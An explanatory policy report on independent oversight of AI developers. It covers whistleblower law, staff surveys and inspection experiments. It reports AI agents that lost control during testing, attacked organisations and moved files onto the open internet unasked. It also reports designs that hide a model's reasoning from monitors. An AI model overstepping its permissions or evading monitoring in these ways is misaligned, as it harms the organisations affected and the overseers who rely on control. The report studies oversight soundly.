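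All three had been arguing for more openness about safety. They particularly worried that new model designs could let AI systems reason without writing as much of it down. Ryan Greenblatt, then at Redwood Research, had drafted a proposal for companies to avoid such designs. Balesni posted a link to it in an OpenAI Slack channel, and by August he and some colleagues had written a similar proposal. Balesni says he discussed his group's proposal with a board member and a senior executive, and that OpenAI authorised him to talk to Greenblatt about it. Associated Press (2026) reported that, according to a later letter from the researchers, he took care "to remove sensitive details from materials before sharing them". Meanwhile, METR had hired Greenblatt as a contractor for its investigation at OpenAI, so he was also speaking to Korbak.

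On 1 September, the news site The Information reported that OpenAI's Astra model used a new technique that made it more powerful but revealed less of its thinking. OpenAI started looking for the source. Its security team called in several employees, including the three researchers, and asked the three to unlock their personal phones. The team found that some of the three had turned on disappearing messages in their chats with Greenblatt on Signal, an encrypted messaging app. About a week later, OpenAI called the three into separate meetings at the same time and fired them.

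Korbak says OpenAI told him he was being fired for how he had communicated with METR, but gave no details and put nothing in writing. In his post, quoted in The Indian Express' *OpenAI defends firing of 3 AI safety researchers* (2026), he adds that he believes the real reason was his months of warnings about losing the ability to monitor what agents think. Balesni says OpenAI told him he was speaking too much to outside safety organisations. Wang says she was told she was fired for accessing an executive's email. She says she had been given this access for recruiting and had asked the company to remove it nearly a year earlier. She says she then opened a sensitive email by mistake and reported it immediately.

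OpenAI's research leaders said the three had "violated clear policies on handling sensitive information", and that the investigation had found a breach of trust beyond what the three described in their letter of 8 October. The leaders denied that the dismissals had anything to do with raising safety concerns, and wrote that the company would continue to forgive good-faith mistakes. Financial Express' *OpenAI defends firing three safety researchers after ‘significant breach of trust’* carries the full statement, in which OpenAI said it generally keeps employment matters private.

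The two sides gave further details to journalists.

| Question | The researchers | OpenAI | What would help settle it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Did they share confidential information with outsiders? | All three say never | They mishandled sensitive information; the company hasn't published what it was | The messages, or a description both sides accept |
| Was contact with METR a reason? | Korbak says OpenAI told him so | It did not link the firings to communication with METR, and alleges a wider "pattern of misconduct" | A written reason for each dismissal |
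| Was Signal a reason? | Balesni and Korbak say OpenAI's leaders cited the disappearing messages; Korbak calls the setting basic security practice | Signal wasn't approved, but it wasn't the only reason | How OpenAI treated other staff who used it |
| Was Wang's email access a reason? | Wang says OpenAI gave this as the reason | It had no problem with the access itself | Email logs and the policy she is said to have broken |

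Neither side disputes that OpenAI fired the three after an internal investigation, that talking to METR was part of Korbak's work, or that he used Signal to communicate with Greenblatt. Greenblatt, whom METR has since hired, denies giving confidential information to The Information. METR declined to comment on the dismissals, according to KJZZ's *Fired OpenAI employees question the company's commitment to safety*.

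Outsiders can't tell who leaked the information about Astra, or whether the three broke a rule that mattered. Disappearing messages may have deleted some of the best evidence, whether it would have incriminated an employee or cleared them.

The two accounts could also both be partly true. A company can have a valid reason to fire someone but use it only because that person is a nuisance. To detect this, an outsider would need to compare the three with colleagues who had done the same things. OpenAI's explanation would look weak if ten employees had used disappearing messages with outside researchers and it had fired only the three who campaigned for monitoring, and much stronger if it had fired all ten. The House Democrats sought part of this information when they asked in their letter whether OpenAI had dismissed anyone else for raising safety concerns or talking to safety groups.

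thezvi wrote that most people outside OpenAI who discussed the case believed the researchers, which he thought was reasonable given the company's record. In April 2024, OpenAI had fired Leopold Aschenbrenner over an alleged leak. He said he had only shared a harmless brainstorming document with three outside researchers, according to The Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Fires Three Safety Researchers Over Signal Chats*. The earlier case is a fair reason to be suspicious, but Aschenbrenner disputes the company's version of that one too, so it can't establish what happened in 2026.

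Forlini (2026) reported in *Controversy swirls at OpenAI over 'abrupt' firing of safety team members* that the researchers worried OpenAI would use the firings to justify ending its work with METR or giving auditors much less access. OpenAI signed a new agreement with METR six weeks later, so the work didn't end. The agreement was narrower than METR had proposed, but there is no public evidence that the firings were the reason.

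### Why the dismissals may discourage contact with evaluators

An OpenAI employee might become more careful even if she trusts the company completely and thinks the three researchers must have done something serious. She knows that one of them had the official job of talking to METR, but she doesn't know which of his actions was unacceptable. Her safest response is to say as little as possible to evaluators.

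Korbak told The Wall Street Journal that former colleagues were now afraid to talk to third parties and to raise safety concerns. The Hans India's *OpenAI fires three safety researchers over Signal chats* reports that Wang said she worried employees would be "too afraid to tell the auditors what's really going on". Both have an obvious grievance, and nobody has published figures on how many people feel this way. But even a modest effect could make interviews much less useful. In the earlier example of a broken monitor, if a quarter of the staff who knew would mention it, instead of half, the chance of hearing about it in twelve random interviews would fall from about 22% to 11%. The evaluator probably wouldn't notice, because an interview with someone who is keeping quiet can seem normal.

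OpenAI needs to be able to fire people who give away secrets. If contact with an evaluator protected employees from dismissal, anyone who expected to be fired could protect themselves by messaging METR. Clear rules would help both sides, and in their letter the three asked OpenAI to explain how employees may work with external safety organisations. thezvi called this "a key early test". He also pointed out that OpenAI would express support for open dialogue whether or not it meant it, so staff need to see that critics can keep their jobs.

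Clear rules can still be restrictive. For example, Apollo must involve OpenAI before having any substantive conversation with unapproved staff. Because the rule is clear, employees are less likely to break it by accident, but they can't approach Apollo privately.

### What whistleblower law covers

An employee who doesn't trust the company's rules would get little protection from the main laws and proposals when talking with evaluators.

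| | California's SB 53 | EU rules | Proposed US AI Whistleblower Protection Act |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who is covered | Employees responsible for assessing, managing or addressing the risk of critical safety incidents | Workers, contractors, trainees, job applicants and former staff who learned of a breach through work | Employees and independent contractors |
| Which disclosures count | A specific and substantial danger to the public from a catastrophic risk, or a violation of the state's frontier AI law | Breaches of the AI Act and other listed EU laws | Violations of federal law on AI, security vulnerabilities, and failures to deal with a substantial and specific danger |
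| Who may receive them | The state attorney general, federal authorities, the employee's superiors, or certain colleagues able to investigate or fix the problem | The company's internal channel, public authorities and, under certain conditions, the public | Regulators, law enforcement, Congress, and people with authority inside the company |
| Is an outside evaluator a protected recipient? | No | Not usually | No |
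| Status | In force since January 2026 | Covers breaches of the AI Act since August 2026 | Introduced in May 2025, not law |

SB 53's protection is narrow. A product engineer who notices a broken monitor may not be covered, because managing catastrophic risk isn't part of his job. Catastrophic risk generally means a foreseeable risk that one incident will kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or cause more than $1 billion in damage. Engineers approving each other's requests without reading them may be bad practice but not clearly a catastrophic risk. A separate California law protects employees in general when they report suspected lawbreaking to the government or to their superiors.

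SB 53 gives stronger protection to the people it does cover. An employee has to show that a protected disclosure contributed to the dismissal. The company must then prove, by clear and convincing evidence, that it would have fired the employee anyway for legitimate reasons. If Korbak was right that OpenAI dismissed him for his internal warnings, this could apply to him, since the law covers disclosures to superiors. He would still need to show that he had reasonable cause to believe there was a specific and substantial danger. The law would not protect the same warning if it were sent to METR or Greenblatt.

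The EU rules cover more people. The AI Office, the part of the European Commission that supervises general-purpose models, opened an online channel in November 2025 where people can report suspected breaches anonymously and answer follow-up questions. Employees can also go public and keep legal protection in some circumstances, such as when the public is in imminent danger or the authorities failed to act on an earlier report. Telling a single evaluator in private doesn't count as going public. However, EU law lets a company hire an outside organisation to run its internal reporting channel. An evaluator in that role could receive protected reports, but the company would have appointed it.

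Many of the staff who know most about frontier models work in the United States. They can send the AI Office a tip, but they can't count on European law to get their jobs back if they are fired for it.

The proposed federal act would protect many more American staff, including contractors, whom SB 53 doesn't mention. Federal legislation could also weaken California's law. Wiblin's *Being a pain in the ass to (or in) AI companies* describes a leaked bill drafted by Anthropic that would stop states from requiring AI companies to publish safety plans, obtain independent evaluations or report incidents. Without those duties, California staff would have fewer violations to report.

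For now, staff mostly depend on their employer's permission to talk to evaluators. Anthropic has told employees to share information with METR, except information about model architectures. The three OpenAI researchers were worried about architectures, and an Anthropic employee with the same concern might have to take it to a public authority that lacks METR's expertise.

A law could solve this by protecting disclosures to approved evaluators, provided the evaluators kept trade secrets confidential and stored them securely. An employee could also report to the state attorney general, who could hire an evaluator to assess the report. That would work under the existing rules, but it would be slow, and many people who would ask METR a quick question would never contact an attorney general.

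### Evidence that authorities can compel

Authorities can also demand information. In a lawsuit, discovery lets each side obtain the other's documents and question witnesses under oath. Transformer mentioned in 2024 that OpenAI's former chief scientist, Ilya Sutskever, had reportedly compiled a list of occasions when he believed Altman had misled executives. In October 2025, Sutskever testified in Elon Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI that he had written a 52-page memo about Altman for the board. Much of the material was second-hand, and he acknowledged that it came from another executive, Mira Murati.

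Legislative hearings can put former staff on the record. William Saunders, who had worked on OpenAI's Superalignment team, told a US Senate subcommittee in September 2024 that for long periods, security weaknesses would have let hundreds of engineers steal the company's most advanced models. Such witnesses appear voluntarily, but lying to Congress is a crime, so their testimony is more credible than a social media post. Letters from individual politicians are much weaker. Casar's group sent OpenAI 11 sets of questions with a deadline of 13 November, but couldn't force the company to answer.

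Regulators can demand information on a larger scale. The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces US consumer protection and competition law, is conducting an inquiry into AI developers. It can order companies to produce documents and written answers, but it normally keeps them confidential unless it brings a case or publishes a report.

The European Commission can require providers of general-purpose models to hand over documentation, and since August 2026 it has been able to fine them for breaking the AI Act's rules. A company that gives incomplete or misleading answers can be fined up to 3% of its worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. The Commission can also evaluate a model itself or appoint independent experts to do it, with access that may include source code. These evaluators wouldn't need an invitation from the developer. The public may never see what the Commission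 learns this way.

California provides the clearest example of an authority learning what a company's voluntary reports had left out. Attorney General Rob Bonta opened a formal investigation of the Hugging Face attack in September 2026 and subpoenaed OpenAI later that month. On 16 November he sued the company, accusing it of misleading the public about its safeguards and creating a public nuisance. According to his *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief*, OpenAI had recently admitted to his office that it had lost control of its agents more than 80 times during testing.

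In late September, The New York Times put the number of known incidents at a dozen or so. Mint's *Trouble mounts for OpenAI* reports that OpenAI had published a framework for disclosing incidents on 16 September, in which it promised to favour transparency "even when significance is uncertain". Two months later, the public learned about dozens more incidents from a lawsuit.

The two counts may not measure the same thing. The newspaper counted cases in which OpenAI's systems attacked organisations or did other things nobody had asked for, such as moving files onto the open internet. Bonta's office calls the 80 "cyber incidents", while the complaint refers to losses of control, which could include an agent that briefly reached a forbidden website and did no harm. Outsiders can't tell how many were serious without a description of each one.

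The attorney general alleges that OpenAI refused to provide those descriptions. According to his complaint, the company answered his subpoenas with public information, blog posts and redacted copies of a few dozen external communications. OpenAI may therefore have given him the number in discussions rather than in its formal answers. If so, the possibility of legal action was enough to get him a count, but he hadn't yet obtained the records behind it by subpoena.

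These are one side's claims in a lawsuit, and no court has tested them. Pusateri said OpenAI had made "an extensive and transparent effort" to deal with the problem since the attack, including publishing a technical report and commissioning an independent one. He also said the lawsuit appeared to single out OpenAI for something every major AI lab had experienced, according to The Vanguard USA's *California AG Rob Bonta Sues OpenAI Over AI Agent Attacks*. He has a point, since Google, Meta and Anthropic have also disclosed incidents. Readers could easily conclude that OpenAI is far worse than its rivals, when part of the difference is that the state subpoenaed OpenAI and so learned about its failures.

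If the case continues, discovery could produce incident records, internal emails and sworn testimony about who knew what. It could also make staff at every AI company more reluctant to write down their doubts, which would leave future evaluators with less written evidence.

### The missing survey

Former employees, anonymous sources and lawsuits can reveal a particular failure, but they can't show how common a problem is or what most staff think about it. An independent survey could, but nobody appears to have published one with a known sample and response rate that asks frontier AI staff about their employers' safety practices. Anthropic surveyed 16 of its employees, but it ran the survey itself and asked only about one model's abilities.

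The July letter on slowing AI development is the closest thing to a count of staff opinion. Wang said that she and 1,385 others had signed, which she guessed was 8–10% of all employees at frontier labs. But signing was the only way to respond, so the other 90% or more may have disagreed, agreed but feared for their jobs, or never seen the letter. The letter was also about the pace of development, so a signature is not evidence of whether the signer's employer has working monitors.

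A survey with a poor response rate would have a similar problem. Suppose an evaluator sends one to 500 randomly chosen employees and 100 reply, of whom 60 say their company often ignores safety warnings. That is 60% of those who replied, but the share of all 500 who would say so could be anywhere from 12%, if none of the other 400 would, to 92%, if all of them would. With 400 replies and the same 60% result, the range would be 48% to 68%. An evaluator would probably need something like a garbled survey, in which no recorded answer proves what anyone said, to get that many replies from people who have just watched three colleagues lose their jobs.

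## Experiments on auditors, inspections and staff surveys in other industries

METR's terms at Anthropic and Apollo's at OpenAI differ in length, subject, contact with staff and publication rights, so readers can't tell from the two evaluators' reports which of these terms made a difference. None of the engagements described so far was a controlled comparison. A researcher would need to randomly assign terms to dozens of similar companies, but there are only a handful of frontier AI developers, and they negotiate their own contracts. Factories and hospitals are more numerous, and researchers have run experiments on how outsiders inspect them.

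### Pollution auditors in Gujarat

Since 1996, the Indian state of Gujarat has required plants that could pollute heavily to submit a yearly audit. Auditors visit three times a year, spend about a day measuring what the plant releases into the water and air, and report to the plant and the state regulator. The plant chooses and pays the auditor. *Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2013) tested what happens when the plant no longer chooses or pays the auditor.

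Under the existing system, audit teams had to renew their certification every two years, no firm could audit the same plant more than three years in a row, and an auditor who filed false reports could lose the right to work. But plants paid an average of about 24,000 rupees (roughly $480) for an audit, while a proper one at a textile plant, the most common kind in the study, cost around 40,000. At that price, many auditors presumably skipped some of the measurements.

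The experiment covered 473 plants around Gujarat's two largest cities in 2009 and 2010. The researchers randomly chose which plants would move to a new system.

| | Existing system (240 plants) | New system (233 plants) |
|---|---|---|
| Who chose the auditor | The plant | The researchers, at random |
| Who paid | The plant, at a price it negotiated | A central fund, at a flat 45,000 rupees in the first year |
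| Rechecks | None that affected the auditor | Engineering colleges remeasured a random 20% of readings, without warning the plant |
| Reward for accuracy | None | In the second year, auditors earned 35,000 to 52,500 rupees, depending on how well their readings matched the rechecks |

Near the end, the colleges also remeasured pollution at a sample of plants in the existing system, without telling the auditors. This gave the researchers a second measurement of the same pollution by someone with no reason to please the company, which readers of an AI evaluation rarely have.

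Auditors in the existing system reported that 7% of plants exceeded the legal limit for airborne particles, while the colleges found that 59% did. Nearly three-quarters of the auditors' readings were between 75% and 100% of the limit, compared with 19% of the colleges'. The auditors seem to have made up readings that were under the limit but not suspiciously low.

Across all pollutants, auditors in the existing system falsely reported about 29% of readings as within the limits. The new system reduced this by 23 percentage points, or about 80%.

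Some audit firms worked under both systems at the same time and reported more pollution at the plants in the new system, so the improvement didn't come just from better auditors joining the experiment. An evaluator's record under one contract may be a poor guide to how it will behave under another.

About six months after the last audits, plants in the new system were also releasing 0.21 standard deviations less pollution (a standard deviation measures how widely the readings vary). Almost all of the reduction came from the dirtiest plants, and the share of readings within the legal limits barely changed. This is probably because the regulator rarely imposed its harshest penalties on plants slightly over a limit, but threatened closure or cut off utilities in over 70% of cases where a plant exceeded a limit more than tenfold. Accurate reports seem to have changed plants' behaviour mainly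 where the regulator was likely to act on them.

The estimate for emissions is also less certain than the one for false reports. It depends partly on a few control plants with extremely high readings, and capping the top 1% of readings reduces it to about 0.11. Duflo and colleagues give reasons to believe the extreme readings were real.

### Why the experiment can't separate the changes

Every plant in the new system got all four changes, so the experiment can't show how much of the effect came from random assignment, central payment, rechecks or the reward for accuracy. The researchers judged their sample too small to test each change separately. Testing every combination would have meant dividing the plants into 16 groups of about 30.

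The changes may also depend on each other. If a regulator assigned auditors but let the fee stay below the cost of the work, auditors would still have to skip some of it. Without rechecks, auditors could keep higher pay without doing more work, or pass it back to the plant as a kickback. Rechecks would be less effective if plants still chose their auditors, because a reputation for leniency would still bring in business.

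Two results give some clues about the separate effects. When the reward for accuracy began in the second year, the pollution that auditors reported in the new system rose by 0.26 standard deviations relative to the old one. The timing is consistent with an effect of the reward, though something else could have changed at the same time. Auditors whose work the colleges had recently rechecked also became more accurate at plants in the old system, perhaps because they realised that a recheck could happen there too.

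For AI, this means that a law copying only one part of the package couldn't count on an 80% reduction in false reports.

The experiment also lasted only two years, and over a longer period the colleges might have started colluding with the auditors they were checking. The auditors in both systems arranged their visits in advance, so a plant could turn on its pollution controls for the day.

### Surprise visits to Danish hospitals

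*Unannounced versus Announced Hospital Surveys* (Ehlers, Simonsen and colleagues, 2017) reports a Danish trial that tested how much advance notice of an inspection matters. The researchers invited all 30 of the country's public hospitals, and 23 agreed to take part. The researchers randomly assigned 12 of them to unannounced inspections and the other 11 to announced ones.

Every hospital received the date of a meeting between its managers and the inspectors, and each assumed that the inspection would take place in the two days before. It did at 11 hospitals, but at the other 12 the inspectors arrived about three months earlier than expected.

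In a study by Ehlers and colleagues, teams of one doctor and one nurse checked 113 indicators, some about patient safety, in the hospital departments they visited. They found shortcomings in 4.0% of checks at hospitals visited without notice and 3.5% at hospitals given notice. The estimated difference was 0.6 percentage points more shortcomings in the surprise visits, with a 95% confidence interval from 1.3 points fewer to 2.5 points more. Ehlers and colleagues concluded that surprise visits were no better at finding problems.

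The trial's result doesn't rule out a useful effect from surprise inspections. The researchers had planned for a much larger effect, a rise in shortcomings from 5% to 10%. If surprise inspections raised the rate by 2.5 percentage points, from 3.5% to 6%, they would find about 70% more problems.

The trial produced more than 16,000 checks, but they came from only 23 hospitals, and results within a hospital resembled each other much more than the researchers had expected. Similarly, an evaluator who examines a thousand alerts at one AI company may learn a lot about that company, but still has evidence from only one company.

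A more serious limitation is that the results were confidential and had no effect on accreditation, so a hospital manager who knew the date had no formal reason to prepare. Ehlers and colleagues mention rumours that some managers decided to do nothing, but couldn't confirm them. An AI company expecting a public report might prepare much harder.

The trial also couldn't measure deterrence. Denmark had never had unannounced hospital inspections, and all the hospitals thought they knew when the inspectors were coming. If surprise visits were routine, staff might be more careful all year, and inspectors would then find *fewer* problems. *Evaluating the Impact of Short-Notice Accreditation Assessment on Hospitals’ Patient Safety*, the plan for an Australian study, notes that the Danish trial didn't look at safety culture. Australia now requires short-notice assessments at all its hospitals, following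 a trial in 2017. An earlier Australian pilot study, which Ehlers and colleagues cite, suggested that more organisations would fail if they got little notice.

### Inspection weeks in American hospitals

The Joint Commission, which accredits American hospitals, sends inspectors for about a week every 18 to 36 months without announcing the date. Barnett, Olenski and Jena (2017) compared patients admitted during these visits with patients admitted to the same hospitals in the three weeks before and after. They used records from 1,984 hospitals between 2008 and 2012.

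According to Healthcare Dive, 7.03% of patients admitted during inspection weeks died within 30 days, compared with 7.21% of those admitted in other weeks, or about 18 fewer deaths per 10,000 patients. The difference was largest at major teaching hospitals, where the rate was 5.93% in inspection weeks and 6.41% in other weeks.

Nobody assigned the inspection weeks at random for research, so this is weaker evidence of cause and effect than a trial. However, patients didn't know when the inspectors would arrive, and the number of admissions didn't change significantly, so a sudden change in who went to hospital is an unlikely explanation for the lower mortality. It is less clear what staff did differently. Harvard Medical School's *Under Scrutiny* reports that the researchers said they would need further analysis to find out which changes in behaviour lowered mortality.

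The two hospital studies seem to disagree about whether inspections distort what inspectors see because they measured different effects. Suppose staff normally follow a safety rule 80% of the time, advance notice adds 8 percentage points because managers have time to prepare, and the inspectors' presence adds another 6 because everyone is more careful. Inspectors would see the rule followed 94% of the time on an announced visit and 86% on a surprise visit. Comparing the two kinds of visit would reveal the effect of notice but not the effect of the inspectors' presence, because inspectors are present on both.

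The Danish trial found that advance notice had little effect, but the hospitals in it had little reason to prepare. The American study compared weeks with and without inspectors, and all its inspections were unannounced, so it can't show whether notice matters. The American study also measured patient deaths, while the Danish trial scored hospitals on 113 indicators. A nurse who pays closer attention to a patient might save a life without changing any of those scores.

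Improvements may fade after the inspectors leave. *The impact of hospital accreditation on quality measures* followed measures of care over time. Four of six patient safety measures dropped immediately after an accreditation inspection, but only one drop was statistically significant, so the evidence is weak.

An evaluator inside an AI company probably changes how staff behave too, which is good for safety but makes it harder to measure what they normally do. Engineers might read every request to give an agent wider permissions during the three weeks that METR is on site, then go back to approving them unread after it leaves. Evaluators can partly avoid this problem by using records from before they arrived. An evaluator with employee-level access could also pull last Tuesday's alerts without telling anyone in advance, which is close to a surprise inspection. Apollo can't easily do that at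 OpenAI, because the two have to agree on which periods it examines.

### Asking frightened staff at a garment company

Some problems leave no record, and the people who know about them are afraid to speak. In *Monitoring Harassment in Organizations*, Boudreau, Chassang and colleagues (2023) looked for better ways to question such people, working with a large clothing manufacturer in Bangladesh whose senior managers wanted to hear directly from workers.

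The researchers surveyed 2,245 workers from two factories by phone, with a response rate of 63%. Nearly all the missing workers were people they couldn't reach. They asked whether the worker's direct supervisor had threatened, physically harassed or sexually harassed them, and they tried three changes to an ordinary survey in various combinations:

- The survey automatically recorded a random share of answers as complaints, whatever the worker had said. This is a garbled survey.
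- The interviewer chatted with the worker about family and hobbies first, to build trust.
- The interviewer didn't ask for the names of the worker's supervisor and production team.

When interviewers asked directly, 1.5% of workers reported physical harassment, 1.8% sexual harassment and 9.9% threats. Garbling increased these reported rates by 290%, 271% and 45% respectively, after the researchers corrected for the complaints that the survey itself added. Friendly conversation and leaving out team names had no significant effect.

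An ordinary survey would therefore have missed about three-quarters of the physical and sexual harassment that workers were willing to report under garbling. Garbling made much less difference for threats, which workers were more willing to report without it. If AI staff behave similarly, garbling would help most with the questions they find most dangerous to answer.

The results still show only what workers reported, and garbling could conceivably make workers feel safer making false accusations as well as true ones. *Monitoring Harassment in Organizations*, by González Torres, Boudreau and colleagues, describes the figures more precisely in a later abstract, as statistics of "reported harassment".

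### How garbling protects an answer

Suppose an evaluator asks 200 employees of an AI company, "In the past month, have you approved an agent's request for wider permissions without reading it?" Twenty have, and they answer "yes". The survey software then changes a random 20% of the "no" answers to "yes" before saving anything. This changes about 36 of the 180 "no" answers, so the file contains about 56 "yes" answers.

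If managers get hold of the file, they can't tell the 20 real admissions from the 36 that the software made up. Any one recorded "yes" has about a 36% chance (20 out of 56) of being true, so an employee whose name appears next to a "yes" can plausibly say that the software put it there.

The evaluator can nevertheless work out how common the practice is. Call the true rate *p*, the share of "no" answers that the software changes *g*, and the recorded rate of "yes" answers *r*. Then

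r = p + g(1 − p), which gives p = (r − g)/(1 − g).

If *g* is 0.20 and *r* is 0.28, *p* is 0.08/0.80, or 10%. The evaluator learns this rate without having a file that proves what anyone said.

The price is precision. The standard error, which is the typical size of the error due to chance, is

√(r(1 − r)/n) / (1 − g),

where *n* is the number of people who answer. For 200 people it comes to about 4 percentage points, compared with about 2 for an ordinary survey in which everyone answers honestly. The evaluator would need around 700 respondents to get back to the precision of an honest ordinary survey of 200. The table shows how the trade-off changes with more garbling, again for a true rate of 10% and 200 respondents.

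| Share of "no" answers changed | Recorded "yes" rate | Chance that a recorded "yes" is true | Standard error |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 10% | 100% | 2 points |
| 20% | 28% | 36% | 4 points |
| 50% | 55% | 18% | 7 points |

The ordinary survey looks best in the last column only because the calculation assumes that everyone tells the truth. If fear cuts admissions from 10% to 3%, a standard error of 2 points or less doesn't help, because the survey is measuring how many people are willing to admit something rather than how many would if they all answered truthfully.

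In 1965, Stanley Warner proposed a version of this method in which respondents do the randomising. In one variant, a respondent secretly rolls a die, says "yes" on a 1 or 2 whatever the truth is, and answers honestly on any other number. But a nervous respondent can roll a 1 and say "no" anyway. Once enough people do this, a "yes" becomes incriminating again, and even fewer people are willing to give one. Boudreau and colleagues avoid this problem by having the survey change the answers, so each respondent's protection doesn't depend on others following instructions.

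### Why small teams are difficult

Averages for a whole company can hide one bad team, so an evaluator would like a figure for each team. Garbling makes this hard when a team has only ten people.

In a healthy team of ten where everyone truthfully answers "no", the software will record two "yes" answers on average, and four or more about 12% of the time. In a team of ten where three people have something to report, it will record four or more about 79% of the time. An evaluator that investigates every team with at least four recorded "yes" answers will therefore miss about a fifth of teams like the second and investigate roughly one healthy team in eight.

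Boudreau and colleagues reduce the problem with blocked garbling, in which the software turns a fixed number of answers into complaints. Suppose it picks exactly two people in each team of ten and records "yes" for them whatever they say. A team in which nobody complains will always show two complaints, so a third means that somebody really complained. If one person complains, the evaluator will see a third "yes" unless the software picked that person, so the chance of noticing is 80%. With three genuine complaints, the evaluator would always notice.

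Blocking also makes company-wide figures more precise. If the software fixes exactly 40 of 200 answers in advance, the standard error in the earlier example falls from about 4 points to about 2.4.

But a manager who obtained the team's results could do the same arithmetic. If the results showed three complaints, the manager would know that someone in the team had spoken and would have only three suspects. In a team of ten who all know each other's opinions, that may be enough to identify the person. Boudreau and colleagues acknowledge that blocking gives workers less protection if the data leaks.

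The garment study also shows why evaluators shouldn't wait for several people in a team to complain. Teams in this part of the data had about seven workers on average. The researchers estimated that 40% of teams had at least one worker who reported sexual harassment, but only 8% of those teams had two or more. A company that acted only after a second complaint would not have acted on the reports from the other 92%.

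### Acting on a report without exposing its source

Even a perfectly secret survey can expose an employee if the evaluator acts on the answers in an obvious way. *Crime, Intimidation, and Whistleblowing* (Chassang and Padró i Miquel, 2019) analyses a situation in which someone in charge wants to stop misconduct and a witness could report it. The person who may be misbehaving can threaten to retaliate against the witness if an intervention follows.

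If the person in charge intervenes only when a witness reports misbehavior, an intervention proves that the witness talked. Threats to retaliate against the witness are then very effective, because the misbehaving person knows when to carry them out. Sometimes intervening without a report can lead to more reports, because an intervention no longer proves that the witness talked.

An evaluator could do this by inspecting some teams at random. Suppose it examines the permission logs of twelve teams, three because of something an employee said and nine chosen at random. A team leader who sees the evaluator arrive then has reason to put the chance that someone complained at no more than one in four. The evaluator has to do nine extra inspections, but those also provide an unbiased sample of the company's practices, which it would want anyway.

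The theory also implies that a low number of complaints is not necessarily good news, because staff might have nothing to report or the threats might be working. *Crime, Intimidation, and Whistleblowing* argues that unverifiable reports can still be used to evaluate a policy, as long as the design accounts for people deciding strategically what to say.

### What carries over to AI developers

The reasoning about incentives probably applies best to AI. An evaluator who wants to be hired again has a reason to be lenient whether the client makes textiles or language models. The size of the effect in Gujarat is less likely to carry over, because auditing there was terrible to begin with. Plants could buy an audit for less than the cost of taking the measurements, and nothing similar has come to light in AI. METR has published serious findings about companies it depends on for access. If evaluators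 are already mostly honest, assigning them at random would remove less false reporting, and it wouldn't change which records the company shows them.

The Gujarat experiment also had more than enough auditors to assign at random, with 42 audit firms in the first year and 34 in the second. If only three organisations can assess a particular kind of risk, and one has worked closely with the developer while another lacks staff, only one is left to choose.

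Duflo and colleagues note that reputation may keep auditors more honest in a market with few firms, but that recent history in the United States suggests reputation isn't enough without regulatory oversight. They also think assignments of more than a year may be preferable in complex fields, where an auditor has to spend a lot of time learning how the client works. Longer assignments seem right for AI companies too, despite the risk that evaluators become too comfortable with the company.

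Rechecks look more promising, but for AI evaluations it would be better to recheck some claims within each report than to recheck a sample of whole reports. If an auditor in Gujarat falsified ten readings, the colleges had about an 89% chance of remeasuring at least one of them, assuming they picked each reading independently. An AI evaluator might publish two reports a year, and a random 20% sample of reports would include at least one of the two only 36% of the time. If 5 of a report's 50 factual claims were wrong, a second evaluator who checked ten claims at random would have about a 69% chance of checking at least one of the wrong ones.

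However, a second evaluator would need much of the same access as the first, and developers already worry about letting one in. A government institute might be the best second evaluator, since it doesn't compete with private evaluators for work. The Gujarat researchers similarly chose colleges, a separate class of auditor that would never have audited those plants themselves.

AI systems also change faster than factories. The typical recheck in Gujarat happened ten days after the audit, and a boiler changes little in that time. OpenAI was already changing its monitoring system on the day METR and Redwood Research began testing it. If a second evaluator tested the monitor ten days later and got a different result, both results could be right. The company would have to keep a copy of the monitor's code, settings and test data from the first visit so that the second evaluator could repeat the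 test.

Some findings can't be checked against an agreed answer. A college can remeasure smoke, but another expert with the same access might reasonably disagree with METR about how much AI has sped up Anthropic's research. Paying evaluators for how closely they match a second opinion could then encourage them to guess what the other expert will say. It would be safer to limit such rewards to facts that someone can remeasure, such as the share of agents a monitor covers.

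Lower emissions in Gujarat depended on a regulator that could shut a plant down. In the year before the study, it had disconnected the utilities of about a tenth of the plants. METR can only publish its findings, though a company might still fix a monitor to avoid embarrassment or because it wants the monitor to work. The experiment doesn't show how companies respond to accurate reports when nobody can punish them.

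The main difficulty with staff surveys is that only a few people may know about a problem. In the earlier example, 20 of a company's 500 employees knew that a safety monitor was broken. If an evaluator surveyed 200 employees at random with 20% garbling, the sample would include about eight of those who knew. The true rate would be 4%, but the estimate would have a standard error of about 3.7 percentage points, so the evaluator couldn't distinguish the estimate from zero.

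Surveying all 500 with blocked garbling would work much better. If everyone replied and the software fixed exactly 100 answers as "yes", a healthy company would produce 100 recorded complaints. If all 20 people who knew told the truth, the total would be about 116. The evaluator would know that somebody had seen something, but not which monitor was broken. The survey would collect only yes-or-no answers, because a detailed answer could identify its author. The evaluator would have to find the broken monitor another way, such as by testing them all.

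The survey questions would also need careful wording. Each worker in Bangladesh was describing what their own supervisor had done to them, but twenty AI researchers who say that a monitor is broken may all be describing the same monitor, or repeating what one colleague told them. Asking people what they have done or seen themselves would reduce this problem, though several could still have seen the same failure.

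Garbling also works only if employees believe that the survey really changes answers. The workers in Bangladesh had to trust that it did, and AI researchers know how easily software could keep the originals. An evaluator could reassure staff by publishing the survey's code and running it outside the company's network, but staff who have seen their employer ask colleagues to unlock their phones may still prefer not to reply.

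AI developers could test some of these methods themselves. Five companies are too few for an experiment like the one in Gujarat, but a single large company might have 40 teams that use AI agents. An evaluator could randomly choose 20 of them to get two weeks' notice of an inspection. The company's systems record what people do every day, so the evaluator could also check how each team behaved before it knew about the visit. The Danish inspectors had no comparable way to do this. If engineers spent an average of ten seconds on each permission request before the notice and four minutes after it, the evaluator would have a good estimate of how much inspectors can miss when they announce a visit.
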